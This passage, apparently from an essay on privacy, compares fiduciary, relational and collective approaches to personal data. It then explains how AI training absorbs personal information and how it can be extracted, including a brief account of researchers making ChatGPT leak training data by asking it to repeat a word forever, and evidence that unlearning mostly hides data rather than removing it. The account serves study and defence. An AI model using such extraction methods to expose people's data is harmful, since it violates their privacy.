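A wage only compensates people and gives them a reason to produce more data. A union that could organise a strike would do more, because the company would have to consider what the union's members wanted. But the union would represent only the people who produce the data. Even if the supermarket's 10,000 volunteers negotiated an excellent price for their diagnoses, the supermarket would still use the results on a million other customers.

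### Holders with a duty of loyalty

Doctors also know things that could ruin their patients, and the usual safeguard is a legal duty rather than payment to the patients. The law makes doctors *fiduciaries*, people who hold something valuable on another person's behalf and must use it with care and loyalty. *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (Balkin, 2014) argues that online services should have similar duties when people have to trust them with sensitive information. The services couldn't use the information against their users, whatever the terms of service said. Balkin's later essay, *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), bases these duties on how dependent and vulnerable users have become.

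The proposal also has a constitutional advantage in the United States, because a stranger who learns a secret may have a free-speech right to repeat it, but a doctor generally doesn't. Balkin thinks the duties should depend on what a service does and how much its users rely on it, so Facebook's wouldn't be exactly the same as a paediatrician's. He also thinks the duties should pass to other companies that acquire the data. The broker would then owe Heron loyalty if it bought her post from the forum, though perhaps not if it worked out her diagnosis from other people's shopping.

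Medical privacy law is the closest working example. HIPAA, the main US law on health records, limits what hospitals, health insurers and their contractors may do with patients' information. It generally doesn't apply to a patients' forum, so a company may be free to sell a description of symptoms that a hospital would have to protect.

The best-known critics of Balkin's proposal are Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. They mainly object that the directors of a company such as Facebook already owe loyalty to its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. In *Symposium*, a summary of their essay, they add that the comparison with doctors is misleading. A doctor can't treat a patient without sensitive information, but Facebook could connect people with their friends without tracking them across the internet. It tracks them because its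 paying customers are advertisers.

In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch (2020) answers the objection that a duty of loyalty to users would conflict with directors' duties to shareholders. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to pursue profit within the law. If a statute required Facebook to be loyal to its users, a director who deliberately ignored it to make more money could be personally liable. Asset managers have long owed duties to clients while also having shareholders, and Tuch finds no sign that courts regard this as an impossible conflict.

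Tuch seems right about the law, but this doesn't remove the worry about advertising. Many platforms would have to change how they make money if loyalty forbids a company to profit from its users' weaknesses, but the duty achieves little if it lets them carry on as they are. Tuch accepts that the model's supporters need to define the duties more specifically. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) takes up this problem by asking whether loyalty means obeying people or acting in their best interests. A forum that simply obeyed Heron could sell her posts once she had ticked the box, while one that served her interests would probably have to refuse.

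The stricter duty would reduce the forum's power, because a court could stop harmful uses even if Heron had agreed to them. But the company would still choose what to collect and how to run its business. Khan and Pozen fear that calling such companies fiduciaries would make people complacent about that larger power. A company can also be perfectly loyal to its users at other people's expense. A genetic testing firm could serve Peter well by telling him about his heart, and also learn about his twin brother Carl, who never became a customer.

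### Viljoen's argument from populations

Salomé Viljoen thinks effects on people like Carl are central to the data economy. In her main example, a company called TattooView sells software to the police for recognising gang tattoos. Adam, a former gang member who regrets joining, posts photographs of his tattoos on a site for enthusiasts and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. TattooView buys the site and trains its software on the pictures. The police later detain Ben, who has the same tattoo.

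Adam agreed to share the photographs and approves of how TattooView uses them. It could also pay him generously. None of this helps Ben. Viljoen therefore distinguishes two relations that data create:

- The *vertical* relation is between a data subject and the company that collects the data, such as Adam and TattooView.
- The *horizontal* relation is between people who share a feature that the data reveal, such as Adam and Ben.

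The horizontal relation connects whole populations. The software would work just as well with pictures from anyone else who had the same tattoo, so Ben cares less about Adam's photographs than about whether anybody may collect such pictures and use them in this way. Neither Adam nor Ben can settle that by giving or refusing consent.

Other writers had described how one person's data can reveal facts about another. Viljoen adds that companies collect data largely for this purpose, so the effects on third parties are not incidental. Supporters of property rights object that companies get rich from data they didn't pay for, and many defenders of individual rights object that companies treat people's inner lives as raw material. Viljoen argues that producing data is also unjust when it creates or reinforces unequal relations between groups.

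In her example, Alice installs a video doorbell and willingly shares its recordings with neighbours and the police. It films Beatrice, who is white, and Cara, who is Black. Both may benefit from the extra security, but Cara is at greater risk of being mistaken for a criminal and suffering violence as a result. Paying Alice for the recordings, or asking for her consent again, wouldn't reduce Cara's risk.

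The argument is very strong against payment but less conclusive against individual rights in general, because Ben could have rights of his own. A rule that nobody may be detained merely because software recognised a tattoo would protect him, and so might the right to reasonable inferences that Wachter and Mittelstadt propose. But individual challenges usually come after the harm, and many people in Ben's position can't afford a lawyer. These are good reasons for the public to decide whether the police should use such software at all.

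Viljoen also imagines a company, Watercorp, that records every household's water use. It can learn people's daily habits from this data and may sell what it learns to insurers. In a second version, a public authority called Waterorg collects the same data to share out water fairly during droughts. Some residents object, but if they can all refuse, Waterorg may plan badly, and the poorest districts, which are also the driest, will suffer most. Viljoen thinks compulsory collection can be legitimate here if the people affected have a real say in its purposes and conditions.

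Democratic institutions for data would therefore decide which data to collect and for what purpose, and would hear from people like Ben as well as people like Adam. They could forbid some uses and require others. Viljoen suggests giving national statistical offices access to companies' data under strict safeguards. She also mentions a proposal by the German politician Andrea Nahles to let companies keep their data to themselves for a fixed number of years, after which it would pass to a public trust. Individuals would keep some rights, including the right not to be identified from statistics meant to describe a population.

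Only this proposal would let the public decide what a company's data are for, so it could reduce the company's power the most. The main objection is that it gives more power to the state. Viljoen cites the US Census Bureau for its strong standards of confidentiality. It has them today, but during the Second World War, after Congress had loosened those protections, the bureau helped the government locate Japanese Americans. The people most at risk may also have no vote. Two of Viljoen's examples concern prisoners and undocumented immigrants, most of whom can't vote in the United States. She asks for special concern for minorities, which courts would sometimes have to enforce.

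### What trusts and cooperatives have achieved

People can also decide together about data without involving the whole state. In a data trust, independent trustees manage data for the benefit of particular people or purposes. In a data cooperative, members vote on how the organisation uses the data. Many such projects were planned but never carried out. For example, Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs proposed a trust for data from sensors in a new district of Toronto, but abandoned the development in 2020.

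UK Biobank has a much better record. It is a charity that holds health and genetic data from half a million volunteers and decides which researchers may use them, so it works similarly to a data trust, though it isn't formally one. Thousands of scientific papers have relied on its data. In 2023 the *Observer* reported that it had shared data with insurance businesses after publicly promising not to give data to insurers. UK Biobank replied that the promise concerned identifiable data. Volunteers who objected could withdraw, but they had no vote on the policy.

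MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, lets people store copies of their health data and decide study by study whether researchers may use them. People can also join the cooperative and vote on how it is run. Thousands have contributed data to a study of pollen allergies this way, though far more people take part in UK Biobank.

Such organisations can reduce a data holder's power, because trustees can turn down a buyer when a patient acting alone couldn't. But they control only the data they hold. If Heron joined a cooperative, the forum company would still have its own copy of her post. Viljoen adds that trusts which pool their members' rights represent only those members. An insurer could use data from UK Biobank's volunteers to work out what to charge people who never volunteered, and those people would have no trustee to complain to.

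### When people ought to share

Medical research on Heron's own illness depends on other people's data, although so far it has seemed that she would always be better off if fewer people used hers. In 2022, researchers reported that infection with the Epstein–Barr virus greatly increases the risk of multiple sclerosis. They used blood samples from a group of more than 10 million US military personnel. The samples were left over from compulsory routine HIV tests, and a study of volunteers could not easily have matched them.

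The philosopher Julian Savulescu and two colleagues argued in 2016 that the duty of easy rescue requires people to let researchers use their health records. Someone who can save a drowning child just by getting their shoes wet ought to do it. Similarly, if Heron's records could help prevent serious illness at almost no risk to her, she ought to let researchers use them. One can also appeal to fairness, since her treatment exists because earlier patients took part in research.

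Both arguments are convincing when the risk is small and the research is useful. They don't support the data broker, because it doesn't rescue anyone. They also become weaker if the records may reach an insurer, so a government that wants people to share has to prevent this first. Even if Heron has a duty to share, it doesn't follow that others may force her, just as people may have a duty to give to charity without a charity being entitled to take their money.

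The proposals treat refusal very differently:

| Who has authority | What happens if Heron refuses | Difficulty for medical research |
|---|---|---|
| Heron, as owner | Nobody may use the data unless the state compels her to sell | Poor patients may sell while rich ones hold out, so the sample is skewed |
| Heron, as worker | She stops producing data and loses the pay | Records from past treatment need no new work from her |
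| A loyal data holder | It keeps the data confidential unless a law requires disclosure | Research that helps only future patients may not be in her interest |
| A public body | It decides whether people may opt out | A majority may require too much of a minority |

In 1998 Iceland's parliament allowed a company to build a database of the health records of everyone who didn't opt out. About 20,000 people opted out. One woman also wanted to keep out her dead father's records, because they could reveal facts about her. In 2003 the Supreme Court accepted that she had a personal interest in keeping them out, and the company never built the database. The court's reasoning gives someone in Carl's position a claim that would be hard to make under the other schemes. But if every relative could block the use of a record, there would be very little genetic research.

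The EU has chosen a compromise in its European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation whose main rules on research will apply from 2029. Hospitals and other holders will have to make health data available for approved purposes, and public bodies will decide who gets access. People can opt out, although member states may override this for certain important public purposes. Nobody may use the data to set insurance premiums or advertise to patients. These prohibitions also protect people who opt out, so an insurer couldn't use other patients' records to raise Heron's premium.

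## How personal information enters AI models and can come out again

Heron's hospital can look up her file, so a regulator can order it to show her the record, correct it or delete it. The AI developer that copied her forum post can likewise find the post in its training set with a text search. But the model itself may also contain traces of the post, spread over billions of numbers that nobody can search by name.

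### From a web page to a trained model

A language model calculates how a piece of text is likely to continue. Developers usually build one in five steps:

1. They collect an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and discard some of it, such as spam and duplicate pages.
2. They split the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and give each kind of token a number. In HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a paper by Hamburg's data protection authority, the example is the name Mia Müller, which one common program splits into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller".
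3. They set up a model with random *parameters*, the numbers that determine its predictions. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.
4. They compare these predictions with the token that actually came next, adjust the parameters slightly to make that token more probable, and repeat this over the whole collection. For one version of Meta's Llama 3, the collection came to 15 trillion tokens, according to Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*.
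5. They train the model further on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing them.

Image generators learn from pictures with captions. In the most common method, developers add random noise to a picture and train the model to remove it, using the caption as a guide. The finished model can turn pure noise into a new picture that follows a new caption. If many pictures of a person have that person's name in the caption, the model can learn what that person looks like.

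Most personal information enters at the first step, through web scraping, the automatic copying of web pages. Many developers start from the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit that has saved copies of the web for years. Scraping collects what people wrote about themselves and what employers, newspapers and former friends wrote about them.

Developers also license text from publishers and from sites such as Reddit. The company that holds the text grants the licence, and it need not have asked the people described in the text. Heron's forum could also sell such a licence.

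Conversations with chatbots are another source, and they can include information about people who have never used one. Pesch's *AI hot mess* quotes Meta as saying that it doesn't train on private messages between friends and family unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI. If Heron confides in a friend who shares her message with Meta's chatbot to ask how to reply, that message may become training data. On 27 May 2025, Meta also began training on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of adult Europeans, though users can object, as HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) explains.

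A chatbot can also reveal personal information that was never in its training data, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. If a chatbot gives out Heron's address, it may have just found the address on a web page. In that case, the remedy is to change the page or the search, and retraining the model would not help.

### What an audit of one image set found

Developers rarely let outsiders inspect their training data, so the best evidence comes from public collections. DataComp CommonPool, released in 2023, is a table of links to 12.8 billion images, with captions, from pages that Common Crawl saved between 2014 and 2022. It comes with a program that downloads the images. Its curators meant it for academic research, but the licence allows commercial use, and people have downloaded it and its smaller versions more than two million times.

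Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, examined a random 0.1 per cent of the dataset, or 12.8 million samples. About a fifth of the links no longer worked. The researchers used software to read any text in the remaining pictures and to flag possible names and identity numbers. Because the software made many mistakes, they then checked the flagged items by eye.

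The researchers found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and the caption gave the child's full name and medical condition. A keyword search for résumés led to 3,634 pictures, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. The researchers could match 168 of these to a real person's public profile, usually on LinkedIn. Since they had searched a thousandth of the collection, they estimated that the whole collection contains between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés that could be matched in this way. Some résumés listed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

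The curators had tried to protect people by running a program that detects faces, which the download tool then blurs unless the user switches this off. To test it, Hong and colleagues ran a different face detector on 100,000 pictures. In 1,445 of them it reported a face where the curators' program had found none, and 854 of these pictures really did show a human face. Scaled up to the whole collection, this gives

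$$\frac{854}{100{,}000} \times 12.8\ \text{billion} \approx 109\ \text{million}$$

pictures with unblurred faces, with a likely range of 100 to 119 million. Most of these faces are very small, and some would be hard to recognise. But the second detector presumably missed some faces too, so the true number is probably higher.

Only about one in 76,000 samples is a matched résumé, so an ordinary spot check would almost certainly find none. Individuals can also do little about copies of their information. The audit found one social security number both on an image-hosting site and on what seemed to be its owner's social media account, so deleting it from the account would not have removed it from the collection.

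The audit can't show which commercial models were trained on CommonPool, but companies did train image generators such as Stable Diffusion on LAION-5B, an earlier collection that overlaps with CommonPool. A model with a passport in its training set can't necessarily reproduce it.

### Why models memorise some text and not the rest

Developers don't usually want a model to be able to reproduce specific items from its training data, but the way they train it can lead to such memorisation. For a text with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$, training tries to reduce

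$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

which is large when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. For most text, the model can improve by learning general patterns, such as grammar or how people describe symptoms. These don't help with a telephone number. The only way to predict its digits is to retain something about that particular number.

A passage that appears once among trillions of training tokens normally has very little effect on a model. But each repetition pushes the model's parameters in the same direction, and a small increase in the probability of each token can make the whole passage much more likely, because the passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, it will reproduce the passage about once in 200 attempts ($0.9^{50} \approx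 0.005$). At 0.99 per token, it will do so in about 60 per cent of attempts. Nikhil Kandpal and two colleagues found in 2022 that when text appeared ten times in the training data, models produced it about a thousand times as often as text that appeared once.

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, is the classic demonstration that a language model can reproduce personal information from its training data. The team had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate hundreds of thousands of passages, selected 1,800 that seemed to be memorised, and confirmed that 604 of them were in the training data. Excluding news stories, 46 of the confirmed passages contained people's names. Contact details appeared in 32 of the 604.

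Carlini and colleagues also proposed a measure of how worrying each case is. As *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) restates it, a model has "*k*-eidetically" memorised a string if someone can extract the string and it appears in at most *k* training examples. A famous speech that a model can reproduce has a high *k*. A low *k* is worse for privacy because a text that appears in only one or two places is much more likely to be one its author didn't mean to spread.

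In 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and others extended the finding to a commercial chatbot by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it began to produce other text instead. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 passages from its training data, some with personal contact details.

Such results don't show how easily someone could find out a particular person's details. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested this in 32 languages on three models whose training data are public. They gave each model the 100 tokens that came just before an email address or telephone number in the training data, and checked whether it produced that address or number. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, produced 1.08 per cent of the email addresses and 0.23 per cent of the telephone numbers.

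Even these figures probably overstate how much the models had memorised. If the preceding text mentions Jane Smith and her employer's website, a model can often guess her email address without having been trained on it. Luo and colleagues therefore measured how much of each answer was already visible in the prompt. Almost no correct answers remained once they excluded email addresses that were at least half visible. Many of the correct telephone numbers followed a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When the researchers gave a model only a person's name and similar clues, it produced the correct email address in at most 0.06 per cent of cases.

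This is reassuring for someone like Heron, whose post may exist in only one or two places. But the models were small by current standards, and the main test used only each model's most likely answer. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns that tests with a single query may not reflect how people use models. If a model produces a telephone number in 1 per cent of attempts, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, though they may not know which answer is right.

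Further training a model on a company's own records is a separate risk. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that such training makes models more confident in predicting personal details. The amount of personal information that attackers could extract varied by language, and the extra training did not consistently increase it in models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

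If a stranger gets Jane Smith's address from a model, it makes no difference to her whether the model memorized it or guessed it. The distinction does affect the remedy, because deleting her address from the training data can't stop a model from guessing it, just as withdrawing from the supermarket's study couldn't protect a customer from the rule about purchases.

### What developers can remove, and when

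Developers can begin to protect personal information before training, by skipping certain sites, deleting anything that looks like an identity number and removing duplicates. This last step reduces memorisation without anyone having to decide what counts as private. The CommonPool audit shows the limits of automatic filters. These work well on information with a fixed format, such as card numbers, but Heron's remark that she hasn't told her employer contains no name or number to detect. A filter strict enough to remove every statement about a person would also remove history and most of the news. Hong and colleagues also mention recent work in which removing some personal details led models to memorise those that were left.

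Developers can also limit what the model retains during training, by means of differential privacy, the guarantee that any one record hardly affects the result. At each step, the usual method works out the adjustment $g_i$ that each training example calls for, shrinks any adjustment larger than a limit $C$, and adds random noise to the total for a batch of $B$ examples:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

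No single example can then move the parameters very far, and the noise hides the small change it makes. The noise also makes the model worse, because it hides rare but useful facts. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters trained this way from the start with $\varepsilon = 2$. Google detected no memorisation in its tests, but said the model performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

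VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each passage of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person. Including one passage can multiply the probability of any result by up to about $e^2$, or 7.4. If the same fact about Heron appears in five passages, the factor can reach $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which is no real protection. The guarantee is therefore weakest for repeated text, which models are most likely to memorise.

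Once a model is in use, its developer can block certain outputs. A filter can withhold anything that looks like a telephone number, and further training can teach the model to refuse questions about private individuals. These measures take little effort and often work against casual users. But Daphne Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that a filter can block every exact copy of the training data and still let through near-copies with slightly different wording or formatting. And if a filter is separate from the model, anyone can run the model without it once the developer publishes the model's parameters.

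*Unlearning* means changing a finished model so that it resembles one that never trained on certain data. Retraining without the data is the sure way to do this, but it is far too expensive to do for every request. Researchers have therefore developed quicker methods that adjust the existing parameters, for instance by training the model to do badly on the text to be unlearned.

The evidence suggests that unlearning methods mostly hide information rather than remove it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested methods designed to keep a model's other abilities intact. On average, the models still had 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. After the researchers stored the parameters less precisely, a routine way to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83 per cent. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning had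 supposedly removed, which restored 88 per cent of the original accuracy on *other* removed facts.

Those experiments concerned whole bodies of knowledge, which a model may have learned from many documents. A single post might be easier to remove because the model contains so little of it, but that would also make it hard to check that the removal had worked.

### Whether a model contains personal data

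If a trained model contains personal data, European law gives people rights over the model itself, and a company needs a legal ground just to store the model. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in 2024 that language models contain no personal data. It said that a model doesn't store the name "Mia Müller", only fragments such as "ller" and numbers that express how often fragments occur together. European courts had treated codes such as vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or that person's property, which a fragment of a word doesn't do. The authority accepted that researchers have extracted training data from some models, but argued that such attacks take disproportionate effort and may be illegal.

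Under the Hamburg view, people can demand access, correction or deletion only for the personal information that goes into an AI system or comes out of it. The view also implies that a hospital using another company's model does not break the law merely because that company trained the model unlawfully.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, disagreed five months later. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal them. Regulators have to judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting training data about any person from it, or of getting such data in its answers, is insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

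The Board has the better argument. The Hamburg point about fragments applies equally to a compressed file, which doesn't contain "Mia Müller" in readable form either. The Hamburg paper answers a similar comparison, with encryption, by saying that no key can restore all of a model's training data. That is true, but it shows only that a model doesn't contain all of that data. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) adds that data protection law has never required stored data to be readable by humans to count as personal data.

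The Hamburg authority was right that a model probably retains nothing recoverable about most people in its training data. But the Board's test covers every data subject. Any capable chatbot can give a well-known politician's birthplace without looking it up, so it is hard to see how a large general-purpose model could pass.

The Hamburg commissioner reportedly abandoned his position at a court hearing in Cologne, after a consumer organisation asked the court in May 2025 to stop Meta's training on users' posts. Pesch bases this account on two people who attended, one of them on the consumer organisation's side. The court allowed the training to go ahead. Later that year Germany's federal regulator asked outsiders whether a language model can be anonymous. Of the 30 respondents, a sixth said always, a sixth said never and the rest said it depends on the risk, according to Bortnikov and Gosten,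 who work for the regulator.

Copyright courts have faced a similar question, because a model that contains a song may be an illegal copy of it:

- **GEMA v. OpenAI (Munich, November 2025).** The court held that well-known German song lyrics were "physically fixed" in OpenAI's models, since the models could reproduce them (European Audiovisual Observatory (2026)).
- **Getty Images v. Stability AI (London, November 2025).** The judge held that an image generator was not an infringing copy because it did not store any of the pictures. The ruling, which Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) quotes, also notes that there was no evidence of memorisation.
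- **GEMA v. Suno (July 2026).** A German court ruled that a music generator's memorised songs were unlawful copies. The judgment isn't final, and OpenAI's appeal in the earlier case was still pending, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026).

The Court of Justice of the European Union may not settle the matter soon. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), on a case about Google's chatbot, Szpunar considers that training involves copying protected works. But he advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on the claimant's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

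The German rulings make it hard to argue that a model can never contain specific content. They don't settle whether a model contains personal data, but the threshold there is lower in one way, because a name and a diagnosis are personal data in any wording, while copyright doesn't protect bare facts.

### What Heron could ask for

Suppose Heron asks the developer to delete her post. The developer can remove it from the training set, so the next model won't learn from it unless a later scrape picks up a copy from another site. This helps because developers often replace their main models. But the current model doesn't change, and if the developer has published its parameters, nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded.

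She will probably get a filter for the current model. When the German regulator asked how companies can honour such requests, respondents favoured measures applied to a system's inputs and outputs in 76 per cent of the answers, and considered unlearning usable in only 4 per cent. So even if *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) is right that people's rights extend to information inside a model, in practice they get much the same remedy as under the Hamburg view.

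Correction is harder still, because a model's false statement may not come from any false record. In 2025 a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, complained that ChatGPT had described him as convicted of murdering two of his children, alongside true details such as his home town. Presumably no document in the training data contained this claim, so there was no source to correct. Pesch argues that people should worry even more about such inventions than about leaks. That seems right for most people, since a model can generate a false accusation against someone even if it has memorised nothing about them.

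OpenAI dealt crudely with one earlier complaint. ChatGPT had wrongly said that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison over a bribery scandal that he had in fact helped to expose. By late 2024, the chatbot broke off whenever it was about to write his name. This blocked the false claim, but also true statements about him and every other Brian Hood. Letting a chatbot check a reliable source before it answers is a better solution, although the model may still repeat the error when it doesn't check.

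To make any of these requests, Heron has to know which developers have her post. CommonPool's curators at least published their links, and the site that hosts them offers a tool for finding and removing entries. Companies that sell access to models often don't disclose what they trained on. Heron can't find out by testing a model either. Luo and colleagues tried eight methods for detecting whether a model had trained on a given passage containing an email address, and none did much better than chance.

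The law has begun to require some disclosure. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has obliged developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under the official template, large companies list the top tenth of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. A Californian law in force since January 2026 requires developers to say whether their data sets include personal information, and nearly all developers of models trained on the web will have to say yes. Heron could learn from the European list that a developer had scraped her forum, if the forum is big enough to appear there, but not whether the developer kept the page with her post.

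Data protection law could give companies a reason to keep their training data secret. HmbBfDI thought that extraction takes disproportionate effort partly because an attacker has to compare a model's output with the original training data, which developers rarely publish. If regulators accepted that reasoning, a company could strengthen its claim that a model is anonymous by disclosing less about its training data.

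## Whether training AI on personal data wrongs people, and who should decide

Suppose Heron learns that a developer did scrape her forum, but the other facts favour the developer as much as possible. A program copied her post along with billions of other pages, no employee reads it, and the finished model never repeats any of it. Her premium doesn't rise and she keeps her job. It is hard to say what she could complain about, and the main accounts of privacy give different answers.

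### What the accounts imply about an unread post

On the access account, Heron loses no privacy through training, because nobody has learned about her hands. Kerr's argument that software can know things about people doesn't change this, since a model that retained nothing about her has no beliefs about her. The developer's stored copy still puts her at risk, just as the diary's owner was at risk while the stranger had it. But the developer can end that risk by deleting the copy after training.

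Control theorists disagree about what control covers. If it covers only who gets hold of information, as it does for Menges, Heron again has no complaint about the model. Adam Moore's right also covers *uses* of personal information, and Heron never agreed to this one. His view is probably closest to what people mean when they object to training. However, the developer mostly wants to learn how people write. A student who improves his English by reading the forum also uses Heron's sentences, without violating her rights. The comparison is imperfect because the developer had to copy the facts about her illness to learn from her prose, and the student keeps no copy. So Moore's account supports a complaint about the stored post better than one about the model.

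Someone can be wronged without being harmed. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into a house while the owner is out, takes a nap in her bed and leaves everything as he found it. He wrongs her because she has the authority to decide who comes in. Heron could claim that the developer wronged her in the same way if she had similar authority over her post. But any member may read the post, and the attempts to show that people own data about themselves were not convincing.

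Her complaint is easier to make under contextual integrity. A developer that takes patients' posts to build a product breaches the forum's norm of mutual advice, whether or not anyone reads them. The forum's purpose could still justify the breach, because a model trained on patients' own descriptions may be better at helping the next person whose hands go numb. But members may write less openly, or take their questions to the chatbot until too few patients are left on the forum to answer anyone. Much also depends on what the model is for. A tool built for insurers to assess applicants clearly works against the patients whose posts it was trained on.

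On the republican account, the stored copy is a problem for the same reason as the forum's old archive. But training the model on her post gives nobody any extra power over her. Whoever runs the model can infer things about her from her other writing, and could do so equally well if her post had been left out. People who never posted anywhere have the same complaint about such inferences.

The accounts also come apart when the facts change:

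| Change to the case | Control over use | Access | Contextual integrity | Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer deletes its copy after training | She still didn't agree | The risk ends | The norm was still breached | The power from the copy ends |
| An engineer reads the post while checking the data | A further use without permission | She loses privacy | A further recipient | Someone has used the power, perhaps harmlessly |
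| Heron gave informed permission | No complaint | No change | Other patients' expectations still matter | A complaint remains if she can't withdraw |
| Outside auditors supervise the copy | She still didn't agree | The risk is smaller | The norm was still breached | Mostly answered |

A developer that deletes its copy, or lets someone supervise it, seems to wrong Heron only slightly, if at all. She and the other patients have a stronger complaint as a group, because a company built a powerful product from their conversations without giving any of them a say in whether to build it or what it would be for.

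### Training without consent

Defenders of training without consent point out that each person contributes very little. If Heron's post is 200 tokens long and the developer trains on 15 trillion, her share is

$$\frac{200}{15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-11}$$

or about one part in 75 billion. No test of the model could detect whether it had included her. But this also means that the developer doesn't need her post, so it could leave out anyone who asked at almost no cost to the model.

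Tiny effects can also add up. The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager notices what any single bandit takes, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Training leaves the patients with their posts, but they could still all lose something if people left the forum.

A second argument is that training on personal data benefits many people. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report by a Brussels think tank, argues that developers and data subjects sometimes want the same thing, for example when more varied data make a model less biased or better at smaller languages. This is plausible, because models trained only on the text of people who had agreed would probably work worst for groups that rarely agree. But it is a reason to include many people like Heron, not to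 refuse when one of them asks to be left out.

Finally, defenders say that consent is impractical. A developer that scrapes the web has no way to contact most of the people whose data it collects. To ask Heron's permission, it would first have to find out who she is, which would be worse for her than the training. This argument is good for scraping but poor for companies that train on their own users' posts. Meta can ask every Facebook user for permission whenever it likes, and its difficulty is that many might refuse.

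Critics of training on personal data object first that people who don't know about it can't do anything about it. Heron wrote her post for other patients, and people who wrote on similar sites in 2008 could not have foreseen a language model. Someone who finds out later can't effectively withdraw either, since deleting a post doesn't change a finished model. Critics add that although many people benefit from using chatbots, a few firms get most of the profits and decide what the models will do. This doesn't show that training wrongs Heron, but it weakens the appeal to wide benefits, because a developer that cites the public good to justify taking the data is usually free to use the model for something else.

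### The balancing test and the Cologne ruling

European law lets companies process personal data without consent on the ground of *legitimate interest* if they pass three tests. The company must pursue a real and lawful interest, which can be commercial. The processing must be necessary, meaning that nothing less intrusive would work as well. And the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. This last test depends heavily on what those people could reasonably expect. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Meta could not use personal data for personalised advertising on this ground, because Facebook users couldn't reasonably expect it without having consented.

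On 23 May 2025, after a provisional examination, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on Europeans' public posts. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate purpose and that no less intrusive method would work equally well, since training takes very large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise.

Several facts persuaded the court to side with Meta. The company planned to use only public posts, which search engines could find anyway. It had announced the plan in 2024 and notified users, who could object or make their posts private. It also said it would leave out identifiers such as names and email addresses. Where users had posted sensitive facts about other people, the court thought the legal ban on using such data would apply only once those people asked for removal.

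The ruling is reasonable for an adult who uses Facebook regularly, read the notice and did nothing, but it is much less convincing for everyone else. Someone whose cousin described her illness in a public post got no notice, can't make the post private, and can't ask for its removal unless she suspects it exists. The point about search engines repeats the argument from public availability and overlooks the change in recipient and use. The court also had little need to discuss asking for consent, because it compared Meta's method only with alternatives that would be *equally* effective. An opt-in would have brought in less data, so it failed that test, even though nobody had shown that the model would be noticeably worse.

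A more general difficulty is deciding which benefits and objections to compare. Suppose a project is worth 10 million units of benefit, and each of 100 million people minds the use of her data by 0.2 units. If a court weighs the whole project against one person's objection, the company wins easily. If it adds up everyone's objections, they come to 20 million units and the company loses. The first comparison is natural when a single claimant goes to court, but it is unfair because it counts all the benefits and only one person's objection. A legislature is better placed to weigh the benefits against everyone's objections.

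### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to address the use of personal data in AI, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, a new provision, Article 88c, would recognise developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest, subject to necessity and a balancing test. The proposed safeguards include "an unconditional right to object", according to a note from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states.

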